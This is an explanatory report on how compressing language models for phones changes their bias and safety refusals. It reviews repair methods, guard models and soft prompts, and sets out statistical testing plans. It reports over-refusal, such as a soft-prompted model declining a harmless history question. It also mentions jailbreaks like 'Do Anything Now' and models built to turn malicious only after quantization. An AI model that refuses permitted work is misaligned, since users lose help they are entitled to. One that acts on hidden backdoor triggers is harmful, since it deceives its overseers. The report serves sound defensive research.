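Compression can appear to increase or reduce a model's bias depending on how bias is measured. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with AWQ made it lean more toward stereotypes on ambiguous BBQ questions, raising its bias score from 3.8 to 13.0. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to stereotyped and opposite sentences, and by that measure its preference for the stereotype fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent, where 50 means no preference.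 Qwen 2.5 14B had a BBQ score of 2.2 at both 3 bits and full precision. Across 13 benchmarks, Marcuzzi and colleagues found small increases in stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, mostly under heavy compression, and a decrease in toxic language.

### Ferrara's one answer in four

A model that picks the unbiased answer on a multiple-choice test may still express bias in free text, according to *StereoTales* (2026). The paper notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, one such test, which leaves almost no room to measure differences between strong models.

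Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, looked for this gap in compressed models. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the models still refuse harmful requests and still choose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but 24 to 27 percent of their open-ended answers contain stereotypes. The open-ended prompts don't ask for generalizations about groups. In one, a landlord asks for advice about late rent and mentions that some tenants are students and others are middle-aged.

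The 24 to 27 percent figure comes from *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara tested several open-weight models, but the figure covers only versions of one, Qwen3.6-27B. These versions answered 320 requests in eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies. It found stereotypes in 23.8 percent of answers at 5.2 bits per weight, 26.7 percent at 2.8 bits and 26.6 percent for a related 1-bit model. The first version of the paper gave no stereotype rate at full precision, so these numbers alone couldn't show that compression had any effect.

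A revision from 1 December 2026 compares the compressed builds with full precision. On requests from the same test set, even the 1-bit model endorsed stereotypes about as often as the full-precision Qwen. In a second task, the models continued an article that opened with a stereotype. Claude judged that Qwen endorsed the stereotype 1.2 percentage points more often at 5.2 bits than at full precision, and 0.5 points more often when Ferrara generated the answers again. Most of the stereotyping behind the essay's "one in four" was therefore probably present before compression.

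Ferrara had warned in the essay that the trend depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B, a small judge from the same family as the tested model, found stereotypes in only 4.2, 5.3 and 7.8 percent of the answers at the three compressed levels. Its rate nearly doubled, while Claude's stayed roughly flat. A third judge, Gemini, was inconsistent. When it rescored 150 answers a day later, it reversed 24 of its 75 findings of a stereotype, probably because an automatic update to its software had added text to the prompt.

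### Losses below 3 bits

The revised paper does find that models at lower precision were much less likely to object to the stereotype in the article task. One opening claimed that atheist parents raise children without a moral compass. The full-precision Qwen declined to continue it, while the 1-bit model wrote more along the same lines. The table shows how often Claude judged that a model had rebutted the stereotype, either by openly declining or by correcting it in the text.

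| Build | Bits per weight | Declined (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 26.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 | 27.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.8 | 17.3 | 43.6 |
| Bonsai-27B, trained from Qwen at 1 bit | 1.1 | 2.9 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 10.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2 | 7.5 | 28.3 |

Rebuttal scores stayed within 5 points of full precision down to 4 bits. At 2.8 bits and below, they fell by 25 to 54 points, while refusal and multiple-choice scores changed by only 3 to 8 points.

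Much of Qwen's drop in rebuttals at 2.8 bits happened because it often failed to continue the article. About a quarter of its answers only repeated the opening, and among those that did continue, rebuttals fell by just 3 percentage points. Gemma at 2.2 bits and the 1-bit model kept writing, but they endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 and 20 percentage points respectively. Gemma's result shows the effect of rounding more clearly because rounding was the only change, whereas the 1-bit model was also trained further.

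The size of Gemma's loss is uncertain, though. The drop shrank from 27.6 points to 12.5 when an answer counted as a rebuttal only if both Claude and Gemini labeled it one. A person who labeled 80 English answers from the Qwen builds also found far fewer rebuttals than Claude did, an estimated 47 percent compared with 76 percent. Their rates for endorsements were close, at 14.8 and 14.1 percent.

Ferrara suggests that safety training gives a model a wide margin when it refuses an openly harmful request, but never directly trains it to avoid volunteering a stereotype. Rounding would then disrupt the avoidance of stereotypes before it disrupted the refusals. This explanation fits the results below 3 bits, but Ferrara doesn't present it as proof. The models studied are also much larger than the ones in phones.

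### Apple's summaries

Apple's 2025 phone model uses 2 bits per weight and generates unrequested summaries of users' messages and notifications. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports a test of that model through Apple's developer framework.

In 900 ambiguous scenarios, Apple Intelligence's summaries invented an association 15 percent of the time, and 72 percent of those associations followed a stereotype. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and didn't specify which of them had tested positive. The summary, shown in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, assigned the positive test to the gay client.

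Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many weights as Apple's model, invented associations in 6 percent of the same scenarios, and 59 percent of those associations were stereotyped. Multiplying the two rates for each model shows that about 11 percent of Apple's summaries and 3.5 percent of Gemma's contained invented stereotypes.

Apple's model did worse when the only ambiguity was which person a pronoun referred to. Across more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different jobs, it assigned the pronoun to one of them 77 percent of the time, and two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. AI Forensics also had the model summarize 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53 percent of white characters, 64 percent of Black characters, 86 percent of Hispanic characters and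 89 percent of Asian characters. A test of factual accuracy could miss this difference, because a summary can be accurate whether or not it mentions ethnicity.

AppleInsider quotes the group's description of its prompts as "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications". It considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, because real messages may seldom contain them. This is a good reason not to treat 15 percent as the error rate on people's phones. The comparison with Gemma is less affected, because Gemma summarized the same texts. The test also used a custom app, and Apple's built-in summaries may run with a different adapter.

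The comparison can't show what compression contributed, because Apple and Google trained their models on different data and with different methods. If Apple's model invented associations in 14 percent of the scenarios at 16 bits, compression would account for 1 of the 15 percentage points. If the figure was 5 percent, compression would account for 10. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to run the same scenarios on Apple's uncompressed model, with the same adapter and instructions.

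## Methods for keeping or restoring safety behavior

If a vendor's build no longer refuses harmful requests, the vendor can switch to a format that does less damage to safety behavior or try to repair the build. Researchers have published repairs for every stage of preparing a model for devices, and most report a large drop in harmful answers. A vendor also needs to know whether the repair works against jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and whether it requires data or weights that the vendor can't get.

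Rounding can change how often a model refuses harmless requests, which makes it harder to measure how much over-refusal a repair adds. Abbas and colleagues gave their eight small models 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. On average, the models refused 18.6 percent of the prompts at full precision and 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but some individual models changed much more. After rounding, Qwen 2.5 0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more often, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 15.2 points less often. If a repair returned the second model to its original rate, comparing it only with the original would hide the 15.2-point increase caused by the repair. A fair test therefore compares the original, rounded and repaired builds.

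### During compression

Critical weight protection, a method from Al Hakim and colleagues, keeps some weights at 16 bits while AWQ rounds the rest to 4. To choose them, the researchers run the full-precision model on 128 examples from each of several public datasets and give every weight a safety score:

score = *S* − *β* × *G*

*S* is the average squared gradient of the loss on harmful requests, which measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. *G* is the same quantity for ordinary instructions. The researchers set the constant *β* to 1, so a weight with *S* = 0.9 and *G* = 0.2 scores 0.7, while a weight with *S* = 1.0 and *G* = 0.95 scores only 0.05 because it matters almost as much for ordinary instructions as for safety. The researchers add a similar score for fairness and keep the top 60 percent of weights at 16 bits.

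In Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ alone lowered the share of safe replies to harmful Korean requests from 15.2 to 9.6 percent, while AWQ with protection raised it to 66.1 percent. For Arabic requests, the share fell from 31.9 to 24.7 percent with AWQ alone and rose to 89.1 percent with protection.

These gains are suspiciously large. Keeping a weight at its original value can only preserve what the original model did, so rounding the other 40 percent must have made the model safer. Those weights matter more to ordinary text than to safety, and rounding them may have made the model more likely to refuse requests. The model remained generally useful on AlpacaEval, but that benchmark tests ordinary instructions in English. Testing it on harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would show whether it had started refusing nearly everything in those languages.

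Memory use is a bigger problem on a phone. With 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits and 40 percent at 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting any record of which weights are kept at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 11 gigabytes, compared with 8 if all weights were stored at 8 bits, and two 8-bit formats had results close to those at full precision in the same study. Keeping only 20 percent of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version still had lower attack success rates than the original on two English test sets, though its score on a multiple-choice safety exam fell by nearly 3 points. A vendor with an open model has everything the method needs, but the researchers didn't test it against advanced or adaptive jailbreaks.

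Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the rounding step to repair damage from fine-tuning. They take the safety-trained model from before the vendor customized it and train a simple classifier on its activations at each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier computes *z* = *w*·*h* + *b* from the activations *h*, and a positive *z* means "harmful".

Next, they round the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The software doesn't retrain the weights; it adjusts only the settings that control how it scales and clips numbers before rounding. For harmless prompts, it tries to keep each layer's output close to the unrounded output. For harmful prompts, it reduces the penalty ln(1 + e^(−*z*)), which falls as *z* rises, from 1.31 when *z* is −1 to 0.13 when *z* is 2. This pushes the activations back to the side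 where the original model recognized harm.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca, with and without harmful examples mixed in. SafeLoRA is explained below. PTST leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it when the model is used.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean data (%) | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data (%) | MMLU accuracy, 10% harmful data (%) |
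|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.5 | 34.0 | 46.8 |
| PTST | 1.0 | 15.0 | 46.2 |
| Q-realign | 0.8 | 8.7 | 47.8 |

Q-realign did best, but by a large margin only when someone had put harmful examples in the training data. With clean data, a safety prompt did almost as well and required no extra computation.

Q-realign needs little computing power by the standards of model training. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took 7 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. However, the figures in the table are for 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights, which are more common on phones, the rate of harmful answers was 13.6 percent and accuracy fell to 45.4 percent. When the activations were also rounded to 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9 percent, but only because the model had become incoherent. Tan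 and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model over-refuses.

### After compression

Q-resafe, the repair that Chen and colleagues propose, trains a rounded model to prefer the original's replies to its own. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method labels the full-precision reply as better and the rounded model's reply as worse. No person has to write or rank anything. The training then reduces

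loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*p*(better)/*p*₀(better)) − ln(*p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse))])

where *p* is the probability the model now gives to a reply, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before the repair, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 when *β* is 1. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method in ordinary post-training.

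Q-resafe also limits which weights can change. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, then trains an adapter that updates only the highest-scoring weights. It rounds the finished update to the same format as the model, so the model stays low-bit. The table shows how the share of weights updated affected a 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Weights updated (%) | Attack success rate (%) | GPU hours |
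|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | – |
| 20 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Selecting which weights to update saves time but doesn't make the model safer. On a build made with QLoRA, ordinary DPO reduced the attack success rate to 2.4 percent in 3.8 hours, and Q-resafe reached the same rate in 1.2 hours. Fine-tuning on example answers without preferences left the rate at 26.9 percent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the preference training. The best way to select weights is unsettled. When Al Hakim's group used Q-resafe's scores to decide which weights to keep at 16 bits, the attack success rate was lower than with their own scores on one test set and higher on another.

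Q-resafe works less well at very low precision. After the repair, the attack success rate was 5.9 percent at 3 bits and 12.4 percent at 2 bits. The 2-bit rate is well below those of the other 2-bit builds but far above the original model's 0.3 percent.

The repair's success in these runs is surprising because the prompts came from UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations that should give the original model little reason to refuse. The calculation behind subliminal learning may explain it. The rounded model has nearly the same weights as the original, so imitating the original on any text may move it back toward the original's general behavior. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vendor without the full-precision model could use GPT, Claude or Mistral as the teacher instead, but if this explanation is right, a teacher with unrelated weights might not restore refusals through harmless prompts.

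If a vendor has already fine-tuned its model and uses the full-precision fine-tuned version as the teacher, Q-resafe will restore only the safety behavior that remained after fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with varied sampling settings and with an instruction to obey the user absolutely, but these are mild attacks compared with elaborate jailbreaks. The repaired models' usefulness scores barely changed, but those scores come from general tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

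### During or after fine-tuning

SafeLoRA, introduced in *Safe LoRA* (2024), edits a finished adapter without any further training or data. It assumes that safety training moved the model's weights in a useful direction, and that an adapter is less likely to do damage if it stays close to that direction. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one:

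*V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned)

The unaligned model is normally the version before post-training. In the paper, a model fine-tuned on harmful data gave almost the same results, so a vendor doesn't need to train a harmful model.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, (1, 1) before post-training and (4, 5) after it. Then *V* is (3, 4), which has length 5. The standard projection matrix is

*C* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ

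Here *V*ᵀ*V* is 25, so *C* has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). If the vendor's adapter changes the weights by (2, −1), multiplying by *C* gives the projection (0.24, 0.32), which is the part of the change that lies along *V*. The cosine similarity between the change and its projection is 0.18, so most of the change does not lie along *V*. If the threshold is 0.5, SafeLoRA replaces the change with its projection. A change of (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.98, so SafeLoRA does not alter it.

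SafeLoRA tests whether a change lies along the safety direction *V*, but not which way it points. In the example, a change of (−3, −4) would take the weights from (4, 5) back to (1, 1) and undo the post-training completely. SafeLoRA would still keep this change, because it lies exactly along *V* and so has a similarity of 1.

Projection can also discard what the adapter learned about the vendor's task. In the first example, it removed nearly all of the change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured this loss by applying SafeLoRA to the adapters from their fine-tuning experiments. The table compares the most accurate version from each method on the two tasks that require written reasoning.

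| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA (%) | Harmful replies, LoRA → SafeLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 35.8 → 32.7 | 11.2 → 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 → 67.8 | 6.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 72.8 → 79.1 | 8.5 → 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 → 81.6 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Science10k | 55.4 → 47.4 | 10.8 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Science10k | 74.1 → 69.9 | 3.6 → 6.7 |
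| Qwen3 4B, Science10k | 75.3 → 76.8 | 14.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, Science10k | 77.7 → 75.9 | 5.7 → 9.7 |

On the math problems, SafeLoRA made all four models safer and both Qwen models more accurate. On the science questions, it made two of the four models less accurate and more harmful. Across the study's four tasks, harmful replies fell clearly in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in two and rose in four.

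The researchers also picked the safest SafeLoRA version of each model, which produced fewer harmful replies than plain LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations. That comparison favors SafeLoRA because they had chosen the plain LoRA version for its accuracy. The safest plain version might also have produced few harmful replies.

SafeLoRA's largest apparent success was with Qwen3 4B trained on ARC, where the rate fell from 48.7 to 5.8 percent while accuracy dropped by only 1 point. Much of that improvement is probably in the coherence of the replies rather than their safety, because the 48.7 percent mostly reflected the judge's errors on single-letter replies.

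The 1,840 prompts were direct requests, so these results don't show how SafeLoRA performs against jailbreaks. Vishnubhotla's group used the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest but not its 250 harmless ones, so the study doesn't measure over-refusal either. To use SafeLoRA, a vendor needs both the aligned and the unaligned weights, which it won't have if the base developer released only the chat version. It also has to choose the threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses SafeLoRA for comparison, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

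### Filters and guard models

A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and check the text, as Apple's guardrails do. The smallest option is a filter that checks only the prompt. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe to answer. Prompts it classifies as unsafe never reach the main model.

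The filter took between 100 and 160 milliseconds on three Android phones, the oldest a Samsung S21. On the researchers' own test data, it misclassified 1.6 percent of one class of prompts and 2.9 percent of the other, so a person who sends 50 similar harmless prompts a day could see one or two blocked. In their broader tests, which included jailbreaks, the filter's accuracy was about 94 percent.

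Nakka and colleagues placed the filter in front of seven small models and tested it with two jailbreaks that the filter had not been trained on. On average, it removed at least 87 percent of the unsafe replies. No unsafe reply got through with DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories. The filter may have recognized the harmful requests, or it may reject nested stories in general. Testing it on harmless requests in the same format would show which. The team counted any reply without a refusal phrase as unsafe, which may overstate how many replies were harmful without the filter.

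The filter doesn't depend on the main model's weights, so it keeps working when a vendor changes the model's format or adapter. It also protects against sabotage. Nakka and colleagues cite work by Egashira and others, who made models that behave well at full precision but maliciously once someone rounds their weights. But a prompt filter can't catch harmful answers, such as the wrong dose of a medicine or a stereotype in a summary, when the question is innocent.

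A guard model can also check the reply. Meta made one for phones, which Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*. They removed 4 of the 16 layers from a small Llama model, trained it with 4-bit rounding in place, and used a larger guard model as its teacher. A guard only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and a category number, so they also cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20. The finished model takes up 440 megabytes, about 30 percent of the size of a 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits.

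On a Motorola phone's main processor, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token. If the guard checks the reply, the user either waits for the whole reply and the verdict, or sees text that the guard may later reject.

In English, the compressed guard wrongly flagged 8.4 percent of safe examples, compared with 9.0 percent for the uncompressed version with about 1 billion weights and 4.0 percent for the 8-billion-weight version. The paper says the compressed guard also improves on the uncompressed one in five of eight other languages, but its table doesn't support this. The false-alarm rate was the same in two languages and higher in six, rising from 6.0 to 13.5 percent in German and from 1.2 to 7.2 percent in French. These figures come from Meta's internal test set. Fedorov and colleagues warn that attacks aimed at the guard may get past it.

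### Teaching the model what the guard would block

In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm try to provide a guard's protection without running one on the phone. They train a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors that the software places before the user's words. Each vector takes the place of a token but doesn't have to correspond to a real word. The model's own weights are stored at 4 bits and don't change during training.

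During training, the model answers a prompt and a guard estimates the probability *a* that the answer is safe. If *a* is high, the training teaches the model to keep its answer. If *a* is low, it raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The part of the loss that teaches refusal is

(1 − *a*) × max(0, ln(1 − *a*) − ln *q*)

where *q* is the probability that the model refuses when it has the soft prompt. If the guard is 90 percent sure that an answer is unsafe and the model refuses with probability 0.3, this part is 0.9 × ln 3, or 0.99. It falls to zero when *q* reaches 0.9, so the training doesn't push the model to refuse more confidently than the guard would. The method needs 10,000 prompts but no labels or example answers.

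For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the soft prompt added 9 percent to the computation per token and less than 1 percent to memory. Running a 1-billion-parameter guard model added 39 percent to the computation. When the main model had 1 billion parameters, the guard model more than doubled the computation.

The soft prompt's measured benefit for the 3-billion-weight Llama on HarmBench depends heavily on the judge. The share of safe replies rose by about 20 points with Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge, but that model is a larger relative of the guard that supervised the training. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the share rose only from 95.8 to 98.5 percent.

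The soft prompt is one of the few methods here with evidence on both jailbreaks and over-refusal. It raised the share of safe replies from 37 to 77 percent under the "Do Anything Now" attack, which tells the model to act as an assistant without rules, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks like those in the tests. On a broader set of jailbreaks, the gain was a little over 5 percentage points. Alfarra and colleagues expect that an attacker with access to the model's weights could still defeat the soft prompt.

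However, the soft prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On 2,000 prompts labeled safe, the refusal rate rose from 27.3 to 36.1 percent, about the same as with the guard itself (35.9 percent). A variant trained with the divergence used in ordinary distillation refused 84.6 percent of these prompts but had a similar safety score, so testing only on harmful requests would not have revealed the difference. On a phone, the soft prompt lowered the model's score on grade-school math from 52.5 to 48.5 percent.

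One of the paper's examples of success is a question about how hackers distributed pirated movies 25 years ago and what obstacles they met. The original model starts to explain, while the model with the soft prompt declines to discuss illegal activities. The question is about past events, so a history student would probably consider the refusal a failure.

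## Testing shipped models at consumer-electronics scale

A vendor that repairs a build still has to check whether the repair worked. Every build needs its own test, because neither the number of bits nor a quality score reliably predicts which builds lose refusals. A company with one product can do this in an afternoon, but one with several device tiers, dozens of languages and regular updates first has to work out how many builds it has.

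### Counting the builds

Two iPhones with the same version of iOS can run different models. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes running the same 50 tasks on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, both with the sixth beta of iOS 27. In each task, the model could make tool calls, which have the app run a function and return the result. The iPhone 16 finished 30 tasks and made 222 tool calls, while the 17 Pro Max finished 49 and made 67.

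An Apple designer confirmed the cause in a reply. The iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max run AFM 3 Core Advanced, and the other supported iPhones run the smaller AFM 3 Core. The designer suggested writing separate prompts for the two models if needed, so a developer can easily end up with two builds of one app. Core Advanced alone may need more than one test, because Apple varies how many of its weights are active by use. The developer found no way to see how many were active during a request.

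Android phones vary at least as much. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* explains that different devices run different versions of Gemini Nano, and names a function that apps can use to check a device's version. Another copy of the page adds that language support can depend on the device's configuration and downloaded models. In April, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini Nano 4 would reach new flagship phones later that year, with several updates during the preview.

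To test across these versions of Gemini Nano, Google prepares a set of test questions for each supported language and scores the answers with models, statistics and human raters, according to a post on the Android Developers Blog (2025). It then decides whether a feature needs its own adapter. The stated aim is consistent quality across versions, so this is evidence that a large company can test many builds, but not that it tests their refusals.

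A vendor with two device tiers, two number formats for each tier and three adapters for each format would have 12 builds to test. Apple's 2026 evaluation covers 25 languages. If the vendor supported as many, it would have 300 combinations of build and language, and it would have to test them again whenever an update changed the weights, the format, an adapter or the software that runs the model.

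### A paired test with an 8-bit comparison

The vendor starts with a reference model, normally the full-precision version whose safety tests it relies on. It gives the reference and the shipped build the same prompts, with the same chat template and settings, and a judge labels the replies without knowing which build produced them. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound harmful.

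Prompts with the same label for both builds don't affect the measured shift. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose labels differ, and calculates how likely such an uneven split between the two directions would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. When Kaya compared Llama 3.2 3B with its 4-bit build on 400 jailbreaks, 67 labels changed. Only the original complied on 54 of those prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on the other 13. The shift in compliance is (13 − 54)/400, or about −10 points, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 2 million tests.

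The vendor should also run the same prompts through an 8-bit build of the model, as in Kaya's study. If the 4-bit build changes only slightly more labels than the 8-bit build, and neither shifts the rate, the vendor has little reason to investigate individual changes. If the 8-bit build does shift the rate, the vendor should check the chat template, the software and the judge before attributing the change to 4-bit rounding. It should also confirm that the 8-bit build predicts ordinary text about as well as the original, since a few 8-bit formats have damaged models badly.

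The 8-bit build can run on a server, and one run per model and language is enough for all the rounded versions of that model. But an app maker that uses Apple's or Google's built-in model can't create an 8-bit build, because neither company releases those weights. The best it can do is run its prompts before and after each system update and compare the results.

A test that finds no significant shift may have been too small to detect one. To conclude that a build is close enough to the original, the vendor has to decide in advance how large a shift it would accept. Kaya's limit was 5 points in either direction, and a build passed if the 90 percent interval for its shift lay within that range. With a supplied opening, the judge's labels gave Llama an interval of −3.0 to +3.0, so it passed. Kaya's own hand labels gave an interval of −9.1 to +10.7. Both estimates were within a point of zero,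 but there were too few hand labels to rule out a shift of more than 5 points.

Someone can also build a model that misbehaves only after quantization, so the vendor has to test the file it ships.

### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the label churn *c* and the smallest shift *d* that the vendor wants to detect. For a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level, an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift requires about

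*n* = (1.96 × √*c* + 0.84 × √(*c* − *d*²))² / *d*²

With 10 percent churn and a 3-point shift, *c* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.03. The part in parentheses is 0.620 + 0.264 = 0.884. Its square is 0.78, and dividing by 0.0009 gives about 870 prompts. The table applies the formula to other values.

| Label churn | 2-point shift | 3-point shift | 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
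| 18% | 3,530 | 1,570 | 560 |

Kaya's 4-bit builds of Qwen 2.5 and Llama had about 18 percent churn in the setting with supplied openings. With that much churn, the 562 prompts in that setting were enough to detect a 5-point shift reliably but not a 3-point one. A vendor doesn't know the churn beforehand but can get a first estimate from the 8-bit build or a small pilot.

Splitting the results by subject requires many more prompts. Wang and colleagues asked 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories, and the 95 percent intervals for the categories were 26.5 points wide on average. A vendor that divided 870 prompts among 14 categories would have about 62 in each, enough to detect a shift of about 11 points at 10 percent churn. A moderate loss of refusals about self-harm could therefore go unnoticed while the overall rate looked fine.

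Testing many builds also produces false alarms. If none of the 300 combinations had shifted, about 15 would still fall below the 5 percent threshold by chance. The vendor can correct for the number of tests, which makes real shifts harder to detect, or retest the flagged combinations with new prompts. Retesting 15 takes a twentieth of the work of the first round.

For the most serious requests, a vendor may care less about the shift than about whether the build ever answers. Even a perfect score is fairly weak evidence that it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so zero failures in 300 only rules out rates above roughly 1 percent. A build that passed could still answer up to 10,000 of a million such requests. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about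 3,000 prompts without a failure, and the bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

### What the testing costs

The estimate below is for the imaginary vendor. All its inputs are assumptions, and the vendor would replace them with its own figures.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Builds (2 device tiers × 2 formats × 3 adapters) | 12 |
| Languages | 25 |
| Prompts for each build in each language | 870 |
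| Length of each reply | 128 tokens |
| Writing speed on the phone | 15 tokens per second |

For each combination, a phone generates 128 tokens for each of 870 prompts, or 111,360 tokens in total. At 15 tokens per second, this takes 7,424 seconds, or slightly more than two hours. All 300 combinations take about 620 device-hours, so 20 phones would finish in 31 hours. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal would double the time.

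Fifteen tokens a second is a reasonable speed for a warm phone running a very small model. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, tested a POCO F6, an Android phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, running a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. With identical settings and prompts, the phone generated 26.0 tokens a second at the start of a long test and 15.4 partway through, as its battery warmed from about 39 to 41 °C. A short speed test would therefore have made the job look much quicker than it is.

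A larger model would be slower, roughly in proportion to its file size. A model with a 661-megabyte file ran at about 21 tokens a second on the same phone. A model with 3 billion weights at 4.5 bits takes up about 1.7 gigabytes, so it should run at roughly 8 tokens a second. At that speed the job would take about 1,160 device-hours. The phone processed prompts at 60 to 74 tokens a second, so reading 870 prompts of 100 tokens each would add about 20 minutes per combination.

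These tests are inexpensive for a phone maker, and research budgets suggest a small vendor could afford a reduced version. Kaya's whole study took about 108 hours of computing on one Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kadadekar used roughly 35 hours of graphics-processor time to generate replies for the safety tests of 51 builds, or about 40 minutes per build. Having Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 of those replies cost about 25 dollars. At that rate, labeling the imaginary vendor's 261,000 phone replies would cost around 570 dollars.

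Human reading costs far more. Kaya reduced it by labeling every pair of replies on which the judge's two labels differed, and only a random sample of the other pairs. With 870 prompts and 10 percent churn, that would be 87 pairs plus a sample of 50, or 274 replies. Across 300 combinations, the total is 82,200 replies. If each takes half a minute, the vendor needs 685 hours of work from people who together speak 25 languages, as well as someone to translate the prompts and check that they still make sense. A realistic plan would be to run the automatic test on every build, then have people read mostly replies from builds that fail, plus a small random sample from those that pass.

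### Screening builds with fewer prompts

Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index screens for damage using the fact that the damaged builds' refusals are longer and more varied. A healthy model tends to open most refusals with the same few words.

The index compares four features of a build's refusals with those of the original: the share that use the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. It scales each change from 0 for the smallest in the study to 1 for the largest, then adds them up, giving more weight to features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43, as the share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and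 its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

On Kadadekar's own data, the index scored 23 of 45 compressed builds as low-risk and flagged all ten risky builds (the nine "hidden dangers" and the near miss) for full testing. The result was the same when the weights were recalculated with each build left out in turn. But detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent, and Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using the same builds.

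A simpler rule would have worked about as well. Testing every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build below 4 bits would have caught the same ten and left 22 of the 45 untested. This rule also benefits from hindsight, so it isn't necessarily better, but it needs no replies from the model. To improve on it, the index would have to find risky builds that the format alone doesn't reveal, and these data don't show that it can.

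The savings are moderate because a vendor still has to generate replies to harmful requests, about 100 per build in Kadadekar's study. For the imaginary vendor, that takes about 70 device-hours. If half the combinations then skip the full test, the total falls from 620 device-hours to about 380.

Kadadekar warns that the index needs recalibrating for a different kind of judge, models with more than 13 billion weights, multi-turn conversations, and prompts in languages other than English. The imaginary vendor would have to recalibrate it for 24 of its 25 languages. Kadadekar also tried the index on published replies from two unrelated models, one of which had refused none of 100 jailbreaks. Because there were no refusals whose wording it could measure, the formula gave that model 0.0, a low-risk score. Kadadekar's software flags such cases as missing data, but a vendor whose automated check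 read only the score would approve the model.

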